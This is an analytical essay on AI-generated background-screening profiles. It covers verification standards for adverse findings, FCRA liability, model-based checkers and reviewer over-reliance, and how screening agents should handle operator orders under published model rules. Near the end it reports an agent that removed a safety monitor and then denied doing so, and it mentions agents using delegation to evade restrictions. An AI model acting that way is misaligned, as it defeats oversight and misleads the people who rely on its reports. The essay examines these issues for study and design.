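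The shield depends on how the information was disclosed. It covers what an agency discloses to a person who asks for their file, what an employer or landlord discloses in the notices the Act requires after an adverse decision, and what a user of the report tells someone it has turned down because of that report. If Teresa learns of the embezzlement accusation in one of these ways, she generally can't sue for ordinary defamation. If a friend at the bookkeeping firm tells her instead, she can argue from the statute's wording that the shield does not apply.

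There are two exceptions. She can still sue under the FCRA's own provisions for negligent and willful violations, so the screening company can still be liable for unreasonable procedures. She can also sue for defamation if the company supplied false information "with malice or willful intent to injure". Many courts give "malice" the same meaning here as in defamation cases about public figures. In those courts, a private applicant, who could normally win by proving negligence, has to show that the company knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

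If a vendor of AI-written profiles persuades a court that it is not a consumer reporting agency, as Eightfold is trying to do, it escapes the duty of accuracy but loses an agency's protection from defamation claims. An applicant could then also sue it for ordinary negligence. But she may never be able to, because the same ruling would mean that nobody has to send her a copy of the profile.

If the vendor is an agency, a dispute can weaken its protection against defamation suits. Suppose Teresa writes to the vendor that no accounting firm ever fired her, and it finds no source for the alleged embezzlement but sells the same sentence to her next prospective employer. It could hardly claim that it had no reason to doubt the accusation. A jury could find that it acted with malice, and Teresa could sue for defamation as well as under the FCRA.

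## What verification standard an adverse finding should meet

Courts usually judge an adverse finding after someone has lost a job or an apartment because of it. A screening company, or the developer of an AI agent, needs a verification standard to apply before anyone reads the finding. The standard has to specify what someone must check and how sure they must be.

### Three questions about every finding

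An adverse finding is true only if the event happened, the person profiled did it, and the record is current and fairly stated. Checking each condition catches a different error.

Checking whether the event happened catches fabrication, such as Teresa's invented embezzlement. Checking whether this person did it catches misidentification, such as the Cleveland fraud conviction in her profile, and swapped roles, such as a witness described as the culprit. Checking whether the record is current and fairly stated catches distortion, such as a dismissed charge listed as a conviction.

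Strong evidence on one question may not help answer another. A certified copy of the Cleveland judgment proves that a court convicted somebody of fraud, but not that it convicted the applicant. The National Consumer Law Center makes a similar point about liability, that a company may be entitled to assume a court's record is correct but isn't necessarily excused for attaching it to the wrong person.

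When a finding depends on several uncertain facts, it is less likely to be true than any one of them. Suppose a conviction certainly exists, there is a 96% chance that it belongs to the applicant, and there is a 90% chance that the broker's copy is current and complete. If errors in the match and the copy are independent, the probability that the finding is true is 0.96 × 0.90, or about 86%. A company that quotes only the 96% ignores the chance that the copy is outdated or incomplete.

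### How sure is sure enough

Let *p* be the probability that a finding is true in all three respects. Let *H* be the harm that a false accusation does and *B* the benefit of reporting a true one, measured in the same units. Reporting the finding brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. It is worthwhile if the benefit is larger, which means

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, *H* = 9*B* and the threshold is 0.9. That ratio is a moral judgment that statistics can't determine. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests a similar ratio of ten to one, which would put the threshold at 0.91.

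A company needs more evidence to meet the threshold for a common name than for a rare one. In the simple model of name matching, a match on name, birth month and birth year is 97% reliable if only 20 people have the name, so a company could report the record without knowing the day of birth. If 38,000 people have the name, even a match on the full birth date is only 37% reliable, and the company should leave the record out. If the middle name also matches, and one namesake in 50 shares it, reliability rises to 97% and the company could report the record. To meet a 90% threshold, the average number of namesakes who match on everything the company checked must be below 1/9.

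For Teresa's name, a match on full birth date is 96% reliable, which meets the standard. If bookkeeping applicants have fewer records than their namesakes, reliability falls to 85%, which is too low.

One ratio of *H* to *B* probably can't fit both a murder and a late rent payment. The formula depends only on that ratio, so a more serious accusation needs a higher threshold only if it raises *H* by a larger factor than *B*. A murder accusation probably does, even though a true murder conviction matters more to a landlord than a true late payment. A false murder conviction can hurt someone's chances with every landlord and employer who sees it, while each of them benefits from a true one only in their own decision. If *H* is 50*B* for a murder and 3*B* for a late payment, the thresholds are 98% and 75%.

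*B* also depends on who is reading. A fraud conviction is much more relevant to an employer hiring a bookkeeper than to a landlord choosing a tenant, but a false one hurts Teresa about as much in either case, so the landlord's threshold should be higher. A company can't estimate *H* and *B* for each finding, but it could sort findings into a few classes by seriousness and relevance and set a threshold for each class.

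It is harder to decide whose harm counts. A landlord with ten applicants loses little by rejecting a good one. If wrongly rejecting Teresa costs the landlord a quarter of what avoiding a bad tenant saves, the landlord's own threshold is only 20%. The screening company Ferretly alerts employers at 70% confidence, which makes sense only if a false accusation is at most about 2.3 times as harmful as a true one is useful. Someone other than the landlord or employer will have to set a threshold that counts the applicant's losses.

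The formula also assumes that a company must either report the finding or leave it out, when it can often check further. Suppose *H* is $9,000, *B* is $1,000, and looking up the court file costs $7, as RealPage's manual checks did, and always shows whether the finding is true. Reporting a finding that is 95% likely to be true carries an expected harm of $450, so the check is worth its cost even though the finding has already passed the threshold. With these figures, checking is worthwhile at any probability between about 0.7% and 99.9%. The threshold matters mainly when further checks are impossible or inconclusive. Companies still skip cheap checks because they pay the $7 while Teresa bears most of the $9,000 harm.

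### Counting matching identifiers

Few companies can calculate *p* for every record, so most proposed standards are simpler rules. The table shows which errors five of them would catch.

| Rule | Fabrication | Misidentification | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of matching identifiers | Only if someone opens the record | Usually, but less often for common names | No |
| Probability threshold | Only if the estimate allows for it | Yes, if the estimate is sound | Only if the estimate allows for it |
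| Confirmation in the primary record | Yes | Only if the file has enough identifiers | Usually |
| Applicant answers first | She can deny it but rarely disprove it | Usually | Usually |
| No findings from the open web alone | Usually | Often | Sometimes |

The Professional Background Screening Association (PBSA), the screening industry's trade body, accredits companies that pass an audit, and its standard takes the first approach. PBSA's *BSOAP General Accreditation Standard and Audit Criteria* (2022) calls for at least two matching identifiers. One is the full name, including the middle name or initial where available. The other can be a full birth date, a current or past address, the number of a driver's license, passport or other identity document, or several partial identifiers together. A company may use a different procedure if it can show that the procedure works as well. According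 to PBSA's *Accreditation Program(s)*, this general standard is modeled on a separate one for American employment screening, whose current version became compulsory for accreditation there in July 2024.

A count of matching identifiers is easy to apply and hard to manipulate. A clerk needs no data on name frequencies, an auditor can count the matches in a report, and an applicant who sues can point to the identifier that the company never checked.

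But a fixed count doesn't account for how common a name is. In the simple model, a match on name and full birth date reaches 90% only if about 2,400 or fewer people have the name. The CFPB said Sterling's practice of matching on name plus either birth date or address created "a heightened risk of false positives". PBSA's minimum is close to that practice, although asking for the middle name reduces the risk somewhat.

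Counting only matches also misses conflicts, such as a different middle name. A better rule would require two matches and no unexplained conflict, plus a third match if the name is common.

Several other PBSA clauses deal with errors that counting can't catch. Automated reports must accurately reflect the source information. This would exclude an invented embezzlement, which has no source, but it would allow a broker's outdated record that the software had copied accurately. A separate clause therefore requires procedures to ensure that records likely to hurt the applicant are complete. Companies must also sample their own results for errors and keep corrected errors from reappearing in later reports.

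Accreditation is voluntary, however, except where a customer's regulator requires it. CPUC, the California regulator that oversees ride-hailing companies, requires them to use an accredited background check company, or to become accredited themselves if they do the checks in-house. Complete Background Screening expects that reports would contain many fewer errors if every company followed the industry's standards, many of which only require compliance with the FCRA. But an outsider still can't be sure how often an accredited company's reports are wrong, because PBSA's clause on identification sets no maximum error rate.

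### Setting a probability threshold

The main fault of counting matching identifiers is that it gives people with common names less protection. A probability threshold fixes this by requiring more evidence for a James Smith than for someone with a rare name, so that their matches are equally reliable. To set the threshold, the company must also state how many false accusations it will accept for each true one, which a "two identifiers" rule doesn't require.

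Its weakness is that somebody has to estimate the probability. Twins, merged broker files and placeholder birth dates can all make a poor match look nearly certain, and a company that wants to report more records can choose assumptions that raise the estimate. Teresa has no practical way to show that her 96% should have been 85%. An AI agent's statement that it is "95% confident" is even weaker evidence unless someone has checked how often its findings at that level are true.

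Fairness is also a problem, because *p* rises with the share of people like the applicant who have records. If a company uses that share, it will require less evidence against an applicant from a heavily policed neighborhood than against an otherwise identical applicant from a quiet suburb. This may be statistically correct, but it exposes the first applicant to more false accusations because of what her neighbors did. A company could avoid this by estimating only how many namesakes fit the record and using the same assumed record rate for everyone. That would reduce accuracy somewhat, but the tradeoff seems worth it.

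### The court file and the applicant's answer

Checking the primary record is the best test of whether an event happened and how it ended. An invented conviction has no case file, and Teresa's case file shows the dismissal that the broker's copy lacks. Some buyers already require this check. Experian, a national credit bureau, requires hits from a national criminal database to be verified in the records of the corresponding county court.

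This rule is weaker on identity. A court file without a birth date may leave the Cleveland conviction as doubtful as before, and in Austin Fraase's case the court's own website had mixed up the twins. The rule also excludes true findings that never reached a court. If an accounting firm fired an applicant for stealing but did not call the police, the only primary record is the firm's own. A prospective employer could ask the firm, but many former employers will confirm only job titles and dates.

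The applicant often has the missing evidence. Teresa can say at once that her middle name is Ann and that she has never lived in Cleveland, and asking her costs the company almost nothing. This helps only if she sees the finding before the employer does. In the process PBSA describes, the applicant can dispute the report only after the screening company has sent it to the employer or property manager.

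An applicant's denial is evidence even though some guilty applicants will lie. If every innocent applicant denies a finding, and half of the guilty ones do too, a denial halves the odds that the finding is true. A finding that was 90% likely to be true falls to 82%, below the threshold, while one that was 99% likely falls only to 98%. A bare denial should therefore be enough to stop a borderline finding until someone checks it, but not a strong one. A document that shows a different birth date should count for far more than a bare denial.

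The stronger objection to waiting for an applicant's answer is delay. A landlord with an empty apartment won't want to wait a week, and an applicant who misses an email could still lose the place. The company could set a short deadline and require an answer only for adverse findings, so most applications would go through without one. If the applicant doesn't answer, the finding should still have to meet the standard on other evidence, because the message may have gone to an old address. The company should also have to produce the source of the finding, since an applicant can do little more than deny a fabrication.

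### Findings that exist only on the open web

The simplest protection against an AI agent's errors is to exclude any adverse finding supported only by a web page, such as a news story, a forum post or a search summary. Anyone can post an accusation, few pages give a full birth date, and several pages may repeat the same mistaken story. Applying this rule requires no estimate of probability. It would have excluded the false AI summaries about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, and it would exclude an invented embezzlement claim that cites an unrelated article.

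A rule that excludes adverse findings that appear only on the web would miss some true and serious conduct. Months before a prosecutor files charges, a newspaper may name a care worker who abused residents, and a nursing home would badly want to know. The rule also needs to be defined carefully so that records published online by courts, licensing boards and sex-offender registries count as primary records, since these are official sources.

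Most of this problem disappears if the agent can use a web page as a lead but not as the sole basis for a finding. When the agent finds a story, it looks for the court case, the licensing board's decision or another official record. Someone then compares the identifiers, requiring more of them to match for a common name, and reads how the matter ended. The applicant sees the finding before the employer does. For the few jobs where a published allegation matters greatly even though it didn't lead to charges, the employer could ask the applicant about it openly and attach the article.

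### The argument for leaving unverified findings out

All five rules exclude some findings that may be true. The argument for accepting this has four premises:

1. A false adverse finding usually harms the applicant much more than a true one helps the employer or landlord.
2. A company should therefore report a finding only if it is very likely to be true.
3. If nobody has verified a finding, nobody knows that it is that likely to be true.
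4. Readers usually can't allow for the doubt themselves.

It follows that the company should leave the finding out until someone verifies it.

The second premise is the threshold formula, so whether it holds depends on the first. The first seems right for most jobs and apartments, because a rejected applicant can lose months of income or end up without a home, while an employer who misses an old conviction usually suffers no harm. The first premise is less certain for jobs looking after children.

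The New Jersey study of criminal records gives the third premise some support. About 42% of the charges on commercial reports did not appear in the official state record. The participants were not typical applicants, but a source with a similar error rate would be far less than 90% accurate. A company could answer that it regularly checks a random sample of its findings and that 98% are correct. It would then have good reason to trust a finding that nobody has checked individually, at least if the sample includes enough common names. The premise applies most strongly to a new AI agent that nobody has tested on people with known histories.

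The fourth premise fails when a finding comes with a clear warning and a way to resolve the doubt, as in *Erickson*. It holds when a landlord sees only "decline", and even a manager who reads a warning may choose another candidate to avoid checking. A warning is therefore an acceptable substitute for verification only if the reader must resolve the doubt before rejecting the applicant.

### What happened when the credit bureaus raised their standard

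In 2015, the three national credit bureaus settled with more than 30 state attorneys general and promised to make credit reports more accurate. The resulting rule, described in *Public Records* (Clarkberg and Kambara, 2018), took effect on 1 July 2017. It required a public record on a credit report to contain a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth, and it required the bureaus to refresh the data at least every 90 days. These requirements help match each record to the right person and keep it current.

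In the simple model, requiring the county to match as well as the name and birth date raises reliability for the most common names from 37% to 98%, if one in 100 namesakes has lived in that county.

The rule removed most of the records. Every civil judgment (a court ruling against someone sued over a debt or other damages) disappeared in July 2017. That month, 49% of tax liens (government claims on the property of people with unpaid taxes) also disappeared. Bankruptcy records hardly changed because they already had enough identifiers. The remaining liens were gone by April 2018, according to Brennecke, Clarkberg and Kambara (2019), in *Public records, credit scores, and credit performance*.

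The law firm Carlton Fields objected that the rule would exclude accurate records merely because they were incomplete. The objection is fair, because the rule excluded incomplete records of civil judgments whether they belonged to the borrower or to a namesake.

If the lost records had been valuable, credit scores should have become worse at predicting who repays. Two companies that design scores tested this in advance by recalculating old scores without the records. VantageScore (2016) removed every lien and judgment from a sample of four million people. Its score's Gini coefficient, which measures how well the score ranks risky borrowers below safe ones, fell by 0.02% to 0.22%, depending on the type of loan.

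FICO (2017) used about 10 million files from each bureau and removed only the records that the bureaus expected to lose. It measured the widest gap between the shares of bad and good borrowers who fall below the same score. Removing these records changed the gap by at most 0.2 points over the whole population, and by between −1.0 and +1.3 points among people who lost a record.

Both companies sell scores and had a reason to reassure lenders, but later results were similar. Brennecke and colleagues, who worked at the CFPB, compared how often borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a loan before, during and after the removals. Between July 2018 and March 2019, 10.6% of people who had a judgment or lien removed fell behind, compared with 3.7% of other borrowers. But their scores already reflected most of the difference, and within each score band the gap between the two groups barely changed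 after the removals. Each period covered only nine months, whereas score designers normally use 24, and the bands were wide enough to hide small changes.

However, LexisNexis, which sells court records, tested scores that still used liens and judgments and found that the borrowers they screened out were 3 to 4.2 times as risky as the ones who took their place. National Mortgage News' *Has removing tax lien data from credit records led to more bad loans?* attributes this result to Tewari, a LexisNexis representative. The result doesn't contradict the other studies, because only about 6% of people had a judgment or lien and a lender would change its decision on only some of them. A large difference in risk within that small group can have little effect on the average.

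The credit industry kept working after the bureaus excluded millions of poorly identified records, but landlords might lose more useful information by excluding poorly identified convictions. FICO found that 92% of the affected people had other negative information on file, such as missed payments, which continued to hold down their scores. If an assault conviction is left out of a tenant report, the report may contain nothing else that indicates the same risk. None of these studies counted how many of the deleted judgments had been attached to the wrong person, so the evidence that the rule helped is weaker than the evidence that it did little harm.

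Unlike the bureaus, background screening companies did not give up such records. The National Consumer Law Center says the bureaus gave them up largely because they were hard to match to individuals, but that many screening companies still match on name and birth date alone, even for common names.

### What employers and landlords say they would lose

The industry's reply is mostly about safety. Sorenson (2021), the executive director of PBSA, told a congressional subcommittee that she supported helping people with records find work and housing, but that property managers also needed information to keep communities safe. A strict standard will sometimes leave out a true conviction for violence, which could lead to a tenant or coworker being hurt.

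This is a real drawback, but loose matching is a poor way to avoid it. Suppose a daycare center decides that the good of reporting a true conviction slightly outweighs the harm of reporting a false one, so *H* is only 0.9*B*. The threshold is still 47%, and for the most common names, a match on name and full birth date falls below it. The daycare center needs a better check, such as the fingerprint searches that the law already requires for much childcare work.

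Employers also worry about lawsuits. In most American states, someone injured by an employee can sue the employer for negligent hiring. The injured person generally has to show that the employer knew, or would have learned from a reasonable check, that the employee posed this kind of danger. A landlord who gives a building manager keys to every apartment has particular reason to look into the manager's past.

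But the duty is to check reasonably, and a standard that requires the employer to check the court file helps it meet that duty. Rejecting Teresa over another woman's fraud protects nobody, and the person hired instead may be no safer. An employer that records which courts it searched, which identifiers it compared and why it disregarded a finding would also have evidence that it took care if the decision turned out badly.

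An employer is in a difficult position if it reads an accusation, fails to confirm it, and hires the person anyway. If the accusation was true and the employee hurts someone, the victim's lawyer will show the jury the report. That risk gives employers a reason to reject anyone with an adverse finding, however doubtful. It is also a reason for the screening company to resolve the doubt before sending the report, since the employer then never sees findings that were ruled out or set aside.

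A less familiar objection is that when a type of record disappears from everyone's file, applicants who never had one can no longer prove it. Fulford and Nagypál (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, found this effect after the credit bureaus' change. Among people with low scores, those who lost a record became 2.3 percentage points more likely to have a credit card. But among those who had no record to lose, credit shifted from people in states and score ranges where such records had been common to people in those where they had been rare. Total credit changed little.

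Fulford and Nagypál compare this to "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about past convictions. Other researchers found that these policies hurt the job prospects of young, low-skilled men without criminal records, apparently because employers who could not see a record guessed who might have one. A verification standard should do less damage, because it keeps every conviction that someone can confirm and removes only the doubtful ones. But where courts withhold birth dates, a large share of convictions could be doubtful, and employers might start guessing again.

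The screening industry's complaint that courts remove identifiers from records is a good argument for better court data, but not for accepting weaker matches. A court could keep birth dates off its website and still confirm to a screening company whether the date an applicant supplied matches the one in the file.

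## Whether checks catch the error, and what an agent should do when told to skip them

A verification standard protects an applicant only if somebody applies it. Another language model can check a finding before the profile goes out, the manager can check it when reading the profile, and the applicant can object to the finding once she sees it.

### Using a model to check a model

A company that wants cheap verification will probably ask one model to check another's work. How well this works depends largely on whether the checker looks for new evidence. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which it does. Agents called Searchers look for answers on the web, and another agent, the Navigator, sorts their findings into claims and the evidence for and against each. The Navigator marks every claim as supported, contradicted or unverified, and sends out more Searchers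 to fill the gaps before it writes an answer.

One test question asked who received a "special mention" in the acknowledgments of a thesis. It gave clues about the thesis's author, including a science award, and dated the thesis between 2018 and 2020. A Searcher returned a wrong name backed by two sources, but it had not checked the date. The Navigator asked for the date and whether anyone else at the university fit the clues. The man's own thesis was from 2023. The search for other people found a 2019 thesis by a different student, whose acknowledgments contained the right name.

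An agent could check Teresa Morales's profile in the same way, by asking which other women with that name might be the one in the fraud story. Searching again for "Teresa Morales fraud" would only bring up more pages about the Cleveland woman.

The table shows the share of correct answers on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, with three different models doing the searching.

| Searching model | One run | Majority vote of eight runs | One run plus Navigator | Eight runs plus Navigator |
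|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' own | 55% | 56% | 62% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 64% | 60% | 68% | 79% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 70% | 67% | 79% | 82% |

Majority voting barely helped one model and made the other two worse, presumably because several runs often made the same mistake. Adding the Navigator to a single run raised accuracy by four to eight points. Some of that gain must come from the extra searching, but the majority vote used eight full searches and did worse, so the targeted questions seem to matter. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the answers were still wrong. Every BrowseComp question has an answer, but many applicants have no record to find, so these scores don't show how readily such a checker would conclude that there is nothing to report.

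A checker that reads the same wrong page adds little evidence. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be true or false. A checker that opens the court file approves 95% of true findings and 10% of false ones, so its approval raises the probability that the finding is true to 90%. A checker that only rereads the newspaper story also approves 95% of true findings, but it approves perhaps 90% of false ones, because the story does describe a Teresa Morales who pleaded guilty. Its approval raises the probability to only 51%. Argus counts each web address once, so one page can't support a claim twice. But two newspapers that print the same agency story have different addresses, so an agent could still count them as separate evidence under this rule.

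A company could instead have a model read the log of everything the agent did. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 2,790 research runs, and experts marked the steps where a mistaken or unsupported judgment affected the answer. About 68% of the runs contained at least one such error, as did 37% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. An agent's record of correct answers therefore doesn't prove that it checks its claims.

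The researchers then gave 1,000 of the logs to four models and asked them to find the errors. On a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, the models scored between 22% and 34% when they only read the log. They scored between 48% and 55% with a method called DRIFT, which lists the claims the agent relied on and looks for evidence for each one. Even with DRIFT, they identified the earliest error in only 20% to 24% of the logs. Newer models may do better.

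DRIFT would probably flag the invented embezzlement, since nothing in the log supports it. It might also flag the fraud conviction if the agent had read only a search snippet, which the method treats as weak support. It could not determine whether the woman in the snippet was the applicant, because it checks the log without opening new pages.

### Managers who read the answer first

Human review is the usual safeguard for AI in hiring, but experiments suggest that reviewers rely heavily on the software's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with or without advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favored one racial group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time.

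Better software may even make reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. If managers react to profiles in the same way, they will be less likely to catch the few false accusations in a mostly accurate product.

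Neither experiment involved accusations. A manager might examine an alleged conviction more closely than a résumé score, though rejecting the applicant is the easy way to avoid the question. Review would probably work better if the manager had to compare Teresa's application with the court record, and say whether they described the same woman, before reading the agent's conclusion. Asking a manager to approve a finished paragraph encourages the kind of deference seen in these experiments.

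### When the applicant's correction arrives

Teresa is the person most likely to recognize a false finding, but she has to see it in time. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that an employer using a consumer report must send her a copy and wait a reasonable period before rejecting her.

Suppose the employer waits seven days, and Teresa disputes the fraud conviction two days after receiving the report. Under section 1681i of the FCRA, the screening company generally has 30 days to reinvestigate after receiving her dispute. It can take another 15 if she sends further relevant information during that time, and then has five business days to tell her the result. A company that used all this time could send her the correction about 39 days after she received the report, or 54 with the extension. The Act doesn't require the employer to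 keep the job open until then.

A landlord has to notify Teresa only after turning her down, and may do it orally. The notice must identify the screening company and tell her that she can dispute the report and get a free copy if she asks within 60 days. Somebody else may have signed the lease by the time she reads about the conviction.

A late correction can still protect her next application. Disputing a fabrication should work especially well, because the company must delete disputed information it can't verify. Disputing a misidentification is less reliable if the company repeats the original mistake, as RentGrow could when it rechecked disputes against the same broker's data. None of these deadlines applies if the profile isn't a consumer report.

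### Checking Teresa's profile

An agent has drafted a profile of Teresa for the bookkeeping firm that lists a fraud conviction from 2021, a theft conviction from 2023 and a dismissal for embezzlement in 2022. Teresa left the middle-name field blank on her application, and the screening company filled it in with information from a data broker that had mixed up her file with the Cleveland woman's.

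Before assessing any of the findings, the agent records where each identifier came from.

| Identifier | Value | Source | Can it support a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last name | Teresa Morales | Application | Yes |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1991 | Application | Yes |
| Current address | Columbus | Application | Yes |
| Middle name | Luz | Data broker | Only if Teresa confirms it |
| Past address | Cleveland | Same data broker | Only if Teresa confirms it |

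The agent can use the broker's details to decide where to search, but it can't count their agreement with a court record as evidence of a match.

The agent then opens the Cleveland court's file on the fraud case. If the file gives a birth date in 1984, it conflicts with Teresa's application and rules out the match. If the court has removed the date, only her first and last names match, which falls far short of any reasonable standard for a name shared by 1,000 people. The company can ask Teresa for her middle name and past addresses without suggesting the answers. She writes "Ann" and lists no address in Cleveland. Unless further evidence turns up, the conviction stays out of the profile.

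The theft case is different because the file in Columbus matches Teresa's name, birth date and address. The agent reads on and finds that the court dismissed the charge, so it deletes the word "conviction". The law and the employer's policy determine whether the profile should mention a dismissed charge, but if it does, the same sentence should say that the charge was dismissed.

To check the embezzlement claim, the agent looks for its source. The draft cites none, and the agent finds no such case in the court records, so it removes the claim. If the draft had included a link, the agent would have had to open it and find the passage about the embezzlement, since models sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims.

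A simple program can enforce part of this procedure without relying on a model's judgment. It could leave out any adverse finding that lacks a case number or other official reference, the identifiers that matched, and a saved copy of the page. This rule would have blocked the embezzlement claim, but it would not show that the saved page was about the right Teresa Morales, so the comparison of identifiers needs a separate check.

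The finished profile should also describe what the agent looked for and did not find. It might read, "We found no conviction matching this applicant's name and date of birth in the Columbus court records searched on 3 December. We did not search other counties." That is much more accurate than "clean record", because the search covered only one place. The company should keep a private note of why it rejected the Cleveland match, so that the next search doesn't repeat the mistake. Telling the employer that a "possible fraud match" had been ruled out would only make them suspicious of the applicant, even though the check had shown the match was wrong.

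This procedure would not catch every error. Checking the primary record would not have exposed the error in Austin Fraase's case, because the court file itself mixed him up with his twin. Only Austin's own answer could have done so.

### An order to list every possible match

An agent may also receive instructions to skip these checks, usually from the operator, the business that builds a product on an AI company's model and writes its standing instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, describes how its models should treat such instructions. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and has a separate usage policy for its customers.

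The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules come from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. An operator's instructions rank below OpenAI's and above the user's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking is essentially the same in the new edition, but the description of the root rules now puts more emphasis on exposing private information and breaking the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most other rules are defaults that operators and users can change.

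Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted manager. It should generally follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets.

An order to "list every possible match" could have a good reason. A daycare center, for example, may have staff who check each record at the courthouse and would rather see too many than too few. Neither company's rules set a minimum number of matching identifiers, so an agent could generally follow the order. It should still label each entry to show which identifiers agree, which conflict and which are missing. It can leave out a record with a different birth date and middle name and still follow the order, because that record isn't a possible match in any useful sense.

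The earlier, October 2025 edition of the Spec supports labeling. It gives "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of the harm a model's mistakes can do, and names expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce that harm (OpenAI, 2025). The later rules are also relevant to how the operator phrases the request. "List this applicant's crimes" presupposes that there are some, and in August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

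A list of every possible match also gives the employer the criminal records of people who never applied. Most convictions are public, so the Spec's rule on private information may not cover them, but it is unclear how that rule would apply to a bulk list of strangers' records.

### An order to drop the caveats

An operator that asks for no caveats may want short reports. The agent can comply by reporting only findings that meet the verification standard, since those need few caveats. It should tell the operator that it has left out the doubtful ones.

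The order is much worse if the operator also wants the doubtful matches included. The agent would then have to present a name-only match as Teresa's own conviction, even though it has good reason to think this is false. Honesty is one of the new Spec's five values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. But if stating uncertainty is one of the Spec's many defaults, an operator can argue that it has switched that default off.

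One of the Spec's examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, counts against this argument. A traveler tells the model to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The model may not invent a death in the family and has to admit that it failed. If "by any means" doesn't authorize a lie that would cost an airline $150, "no caveats" can hardly authorize one that could lose Teresa a job. The cases differ somewhat, however, because the traveler never asked for a lie, whereas this operator explicitly told the agent to remove the warning.

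Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to create false impressions, even through selective framing or technically true statements. It also lists not deceiving or harming third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional. An agent that follows it should refuse to present a name-only match as fact.

An agent also cannot avoid the problem by having another agent write the profile without caveats. According to thezvi, under the new Spec, models should not use delegation to get around a restriction.

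### An order to hide the research

Keeping a background search confidential is normal business practice. An agent normally has no contact with the applicant, and it deceives nobody by not writing to her. If Teresa asks the screening company's chatbot whether it has researched her, it could decline to answer and refer her to staff, but under Anthropic's constitution it could not falsely tell her that no search took place.

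An order to search without the applicant's knowledge may also be illegal, because an employer needs her written permission to buy a consumer report. The Spec's root rules are meant to keep a model from helping to break the law. But an agent may not know whether its profile is a consumer report, and the courts have not yet decided that question for products like Eightfold's. The agent can at least ask the operator whether the applicant has given permission.

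The companies' usage policies add less protection than they might seem to. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, treats employment and housing decisions as high-risk uses that require review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved. But these requirements apply when the output goes directly to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A profile that a vendor sells to an employer therefore seems to fall outside them, even though it influences a decision the policy classes as high-risk. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions about jobs or housing without human review, but a manager who approves whatever the profile recommends might technically satisfy that rule.

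### Whether to obey

The main reason to obey is that the operator has information the agent lacks, such as whether Teresa signed a consent form and whether staff will check every match. An agent that refuses because it assumes the worst could block a lawful check on someone applying to work in a nursing home. In a passage thezvi quotes, the Spec warns that a model that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgment with its own. Businesses also need to predict what a model will do, and a court can hold them, not the model, responsible.

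In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI also argued that operators who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will lose out to competitors. This is reasonable for a shopping assistant, whose users can leave, but it doesn't help Teresa, who is neither the user nor the customer.

The main reason for an agent to refuse some orders is that Teresa can't correct an instruction she has never seen, and a single instruction from the operator applies to every applicant. The operator loses little when the agent refuses, since the agent can still deliver every finding that someone has verified. The Spec's value of "care" also supports refusing, because it includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects.

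An agent should obey orders that limit how much it reports or whom it contacts, but it should refuse to state a doubtful match as fact or to lie to the applicant. It should refuse openly. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to hand over weaker work while pretending that it is complete, and if an agent quietly shortened a list of possible matches, the operator could wrongly believe the list included all of them.

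Neither set of rules settles how much an operator's promise that "a human will verify this" should count if the agent can't confirm it, or how to weigh an employer's convenience against a stranger's reputation. The new Spec may also have loosened a relevant rule. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, so operators can explicitly override it. If a false accusation counts as a side effect of a search, an operator can therefore remove that protection for the applicant. For cases the instructions don't cover, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment, which gives an applicant little to rely on.

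An agent may also break its written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Constantin reports that a week before the revision, the company said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A screening company can test the agent it uses. It could give the agent a few hundred invented applicants, each sharing a name with someone who has a conviction, tell it to leave out all caveats, and count how many of those convictions the agent reports as the applicant's own.
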